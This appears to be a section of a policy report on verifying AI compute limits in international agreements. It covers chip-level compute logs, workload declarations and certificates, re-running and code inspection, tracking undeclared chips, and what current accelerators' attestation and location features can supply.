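Distributed knowledge is of no use to a regulator until somebody combines the records. Sending every chip's full record to one place would be impractical and would expose the developer's secrets. Petrie and Aarne propose a method that passes along only a list of counts:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory of results from earlier jobs.
2. Its governor creates a new identifier for the session, sets the count to zero and starts counting the chip's operations, for example with performance counters.
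3. When the chip sends data to another chip, its governor attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to that data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving governor adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs contain the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. When a result leaves the group, a governor signs a certificate that includes the log. The sum of the entries is the total compute that could have contributed to the result.

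The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| After this event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does its work | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| B receives A's result and does its own work | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

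Both logs now add up to the correct total of 3,000. If each chip had kept only a running total, B would have reported 3,000, and A would have added this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000.

The method depends on the authenticated links described above. Without them, an operator could change the counts in transit, or a chip without a governor could attach a log with values that were too low.

It also solves part of the labeling problem in reinforcement learning. Chips that generate rollouts do only inference, but they send their counts with the rollouts to the chips that update the weights. The total therefore includes their work, and no governor has to classify that work as training or inference.

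The total can be too high, because it includes everything a chip has done since its last restart. If a chip ran inference for customers for a month and then joined a small fine-tuning job, that month's inference would count toward the new model. Operators would have to restart chips between jobs to prevent this. The total can also be too low, since it may leave out work whose results the chip never sent, such as discarded attempts at generating training text.

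Data from outside the group is harder to deal with because a file of training examples could contain the results of earlier computation, which would be missing from the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the governor log a hash of all incoming data, so that an auditor can later confirm where the data came from. Alternatively, the system could accept only data that is already some months old. They calculate that if the system stopped every run at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by continuing from one run to the next. A delay of even a few seconds might hinder separate groups from training together, because they would have to exchange results constantly.

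Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which they consider small next to the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. That comparison may be too optimistic for some communication methods. At 28 bytes per chip, the log for 16,384 chips takes about 0.46 megabytes. In the earlier example of a simple ring of that size, each message was only 0.85 megabytes, so attaching the full log would make each message about 50% larger. Governors could send the log less often or combine the counts for groups of chips, which Petrie and Aarne also suggest. Their proposal is a sketch that depends on each governor already having a reliable count for its own chip.

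### Purpose and definitions

The purpose of a job can remain unknown even after every governor has shared its records. Petrie and colleagues point out that their device can't establish who really benefits from a workload and has little information about what happens to the outputs once they leave. The operator can state a purpose, and interviews, financial records or intelligence might support or contradict it. A governor could check only the parts that concern the computation. For example, it could confirm that a model described as a customer-service chatbot ran with the declared safety filter, but not that the people using it were customers.

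An authority could investigate a job's purpose and then sign a license for the job. The governor would check the signature, the expiry date and whether the job matched the one described in the license. It could do this without any evidence about the purpose.

The rule also has to define its terms, even those that sound purely technical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a chip may perform more operations than a developer reports, because training programs often repeat part of the forward pass to save memory. Suppose a run takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula of 6 FLOP per weight per token. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per weight per token, or about 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The run therefore exceeds a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold only if the rule counts the repeated operations.

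Somebody must settle such questions before a governor can apply the rule. The parties could turn their agreed definitions into software and sign it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a governor accept a new version only with valid signatures from a minimum number of parties, such as five of seven. This check shows that the parties approved the definition, but not that it serves their aims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that a limit on FLOP or on a test score may not capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities.

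### Declaring a job and checking the declaration

Much of the missing information is already available to the operator, who knows what the job is and where everything is stored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes to use this knowledge through workload certificates, which are signed statements of how a chip produced its results. They rely on secure boot to make sure that the chip runs the approved monitoring software, and work as follows:

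1. The operator loads a job along with a declaration in a fixed format. This states whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and users' requests.
2. The monitoring software tests the declaration against the code and the data it observes while the job runs. In a training job, for example, the declared weights should be the main output at the end.
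3. It checks whether the model, data and code have the properties the rule requires.
4. The chip signs a certificate of the result.

Some of the tests might be too complex for the chip, or the verifier might want to keep them secret. In either case, the software could sign a log of the data for the verifier to analyze later on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

The verifier also has to know that no certificates are missing. One solution is for the chip to keep a protected counter that goes up with each certificate. If the counter is at 500 and the operator presents 499 certificates, one is missing. The chips could also be designed to slow down unless they regularly receive confirmation that the verifier has their certificates.

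Testing a declaration is easier than identifying a job without one because the governor has to check only one account of what the chip is doing. Suppose an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory in use. Without a declaration, the governor would have to work out which arrays might be weights, what format they are in, and whether any change to them could be an update before it could rule out training. Now suppose the operator declares that 14 gigabytes at a certain address hold the weights of a model used only for inference. Those weights must stay the same throughout the job, so the governor can divide them into 14,000 one-megabyte blocks, hash a random sample, and hash the same blocks again later to see whether they have changed. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model would change at least a few weights in nearly every block, so checking a handful of blocks would reveal it. If a more selective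 method changed only 1% of the blocks, a random sample of 500 would still have a more than 99% chance of including at least one changed block.

The operator would also need to explain the other 66 gigabytes, since they could contain a second model. The operator might declare them as a KV cache, and the governor could check this by recomputing a few entries from the weights and the users' requests. If the operator couldn't explain part of the memory, the governor could check further without having to prove that the chip was training a model.

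Declarations can come before a job or during it. Petrie and Aarne note that a declaration made in advance can't fully describe a mixture-of-experts model, because the choice of experts depends on the data. The operator would have to declare each operation as it happened. At their estimate of 10 kilobytes a second per chip, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second. That is too much for each governor to keep a full copy, so the governors would have to divide the analysis among themselves.

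The approach is mostly untested. Open-source software implements a limited version of the certificates, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the second step as an open research problem if the operator may have hidden what the code does or where the weights are. Nobody has published error rates for the approach like those for detecting training from telemetry.

### Re-running samples and reading code

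A verifier could test a declaration by repeating parts of the declared job or by reading its code.

Shavit proposed re-running for training records. It also works for inference, where the verifier would repeat a sample of users' requests on a trusted cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as moderately feasible and estimates that it needs one to five years of development. It would also need a lot of hardware, since repeating 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 80 H100s working for a year.

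A successful repeat shows that the declared program produces the declared results. The verifier also needs evidence that the operator did the work rather than constructing a record that passes the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* collects more than a dozen checks for this, such as whether the starting weights were random, whether the model's progress follows the usual trends, and whether the operator had enough spare compute to fabricate a record. It is unclear which combination would be sufficient.

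Code inspection requires almost no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses it as an example of how greater access can make up for immature tools. Inspectors could begin as soon as a government let them in, but they would see some of its most valuable secrets. They would also need to confirm that the chips ran the code they had read. One compromise is to let inspectors read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then monitor only the power use. They would have to inspect the code again whenever the workload changed substantially.

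Reading the code shows what a program can do, while re-running shows what it did with particular data. The two methods can support each other if the operator has to write the code in a form that is easy to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests dividing training code into a forward pass that ends in a measure of error, a backward pass, and an update of the form

new weights = old weights + *u*(*g*₁, …, *gₜ*),

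where *g*₁ to *gₜ* are the gradients so far and *u* is a short, simple function. The verifier can replace the backward pass with a trusted version and confirm that it gives the same gradients. The update rule is short enough to examine in full, which leaves the forward pass and error measure as the main places to look for hidden behavior.

This gives developers less freedom. Evolution strategies, for example, have no backward pass and would not fit this form, so a treaty would have to provide another format for them or forbid them.

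| | Re-running samples | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Main question answered | Does the declared job give the declared results? | What is the program able to do? |
| What the operator hands over | Code, data and intermediate results | Code |
| What the verifier needs | A trusted cluster | Skilled inspectors and proof that this code ran |
| Readiness | One to five years of development | Possible now, given access |

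### Jobs and chips that nobody declared

Every check so far starts with a declaration, so it can miss work the operator doesn't declare. For known chips, the verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. At the rate used above, 10,000 H100s perform 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the operator accounted for 99% of this, the remaining 1% would still be 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for a single training run.

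It is hard to work out precisely how much computation the chips did from only the number of hours they were busy. Suppose an operator reports that a job ran at 40% of peak speed and needed all 10,000 chips. If it actually ran at 50%, it needed only 8,000, and the other 2,000 were free for other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently, which makes spare capacity harder to hide but puts honest operators with slow software under suspicion. A trustworthy count of the operations on each chip would remove much of this guesswork.

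A governor can't account for chips that don't have one. A hidden data center of ordinary H100s would produce no certificates, and other chips' records might not show any trace of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers, because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could also help. Tracking is harder because so many chips are already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023, and estimates that replacing that many H100s would cost $120 billion.

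### What accelerators on sale in 2026 can supply

Current chips can help most with identity. According to Ansari, NVIDIA builds a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. The chip can use this key for attestation, which means signing a report that lets another party confirm the chip's identity and the firmware it started with. NVIDIA still offers attestation software for its data center GPUs, under terms it last updated in September 2026. These features are part of confidential computing, which protects customers' data from the owner of the machine. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's version did not yet cover jobs on several GPUs. NVIDIA had indicated that the next generation would, so this limit may not apply to the newest chips.

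Cloud companies already use this kind of attestation commercially, but it may not withstand a government that possesses the chips. Ansari thinks that governance tools built on the existing technology need more engineering but no fundamental research, and that a version able to resist such a government still needs research and development.

A chip's location can be determined approximately. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) described a pilot that estimates a chip's country or region from the delay when it communicates with NVIDIA's servers, without changing the chip. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that customers would install the software themselves and that Blackwell chips would get it first. NVIDIA calls the service optional, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new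 software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that this may limit its value against smugglers. It would also limit its value against a state that wanted to hide its chips. A treaty would also need reference servers that all parties trusted. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million over several years.

For the compute total, today's chips have useful parts but no complete system. The H100 already has counters for operations and link traffic. Ansari nevertheless rates on-chip metering, meaning a hardware count of FLOP that a regulator could rely on, as "requires R&D". This is the third of four levels, below "currently deployable" and "near-term" and above "speculative", and it means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari compares three designs:

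- **Existing counters with added controls.** This is the cheapest option, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent.
- **A separate guarantee processor, as in flexHEG.** It is easier to protect physically, but everything depends on one device, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip's communication.
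- **Thousands of small security blocks across the chip.** Each would use up an allowance as the chip worked, and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. The proposed 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, though Ansari doubts that such small blocks could include enough protection.

Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for treaties. The rating is based on a review of published work, not on hardware tests. If development had started when Ansari's review appeared in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034, according to the timeline it cites.

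Until then, inspectors could supply a simpler fact, that a group of chips is too isolated to join a larger run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. The external links could carry text for users but not the gradients of ordinary data-parallel training. The paper estimates that this arrangement could be ready in less than a year with existing network equipment, cameras and inspections, although low-communication training methods make it less reliable. A group can also do a lot of computation by itself. At the rate used above, 128 H100s would take more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than eight months to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.
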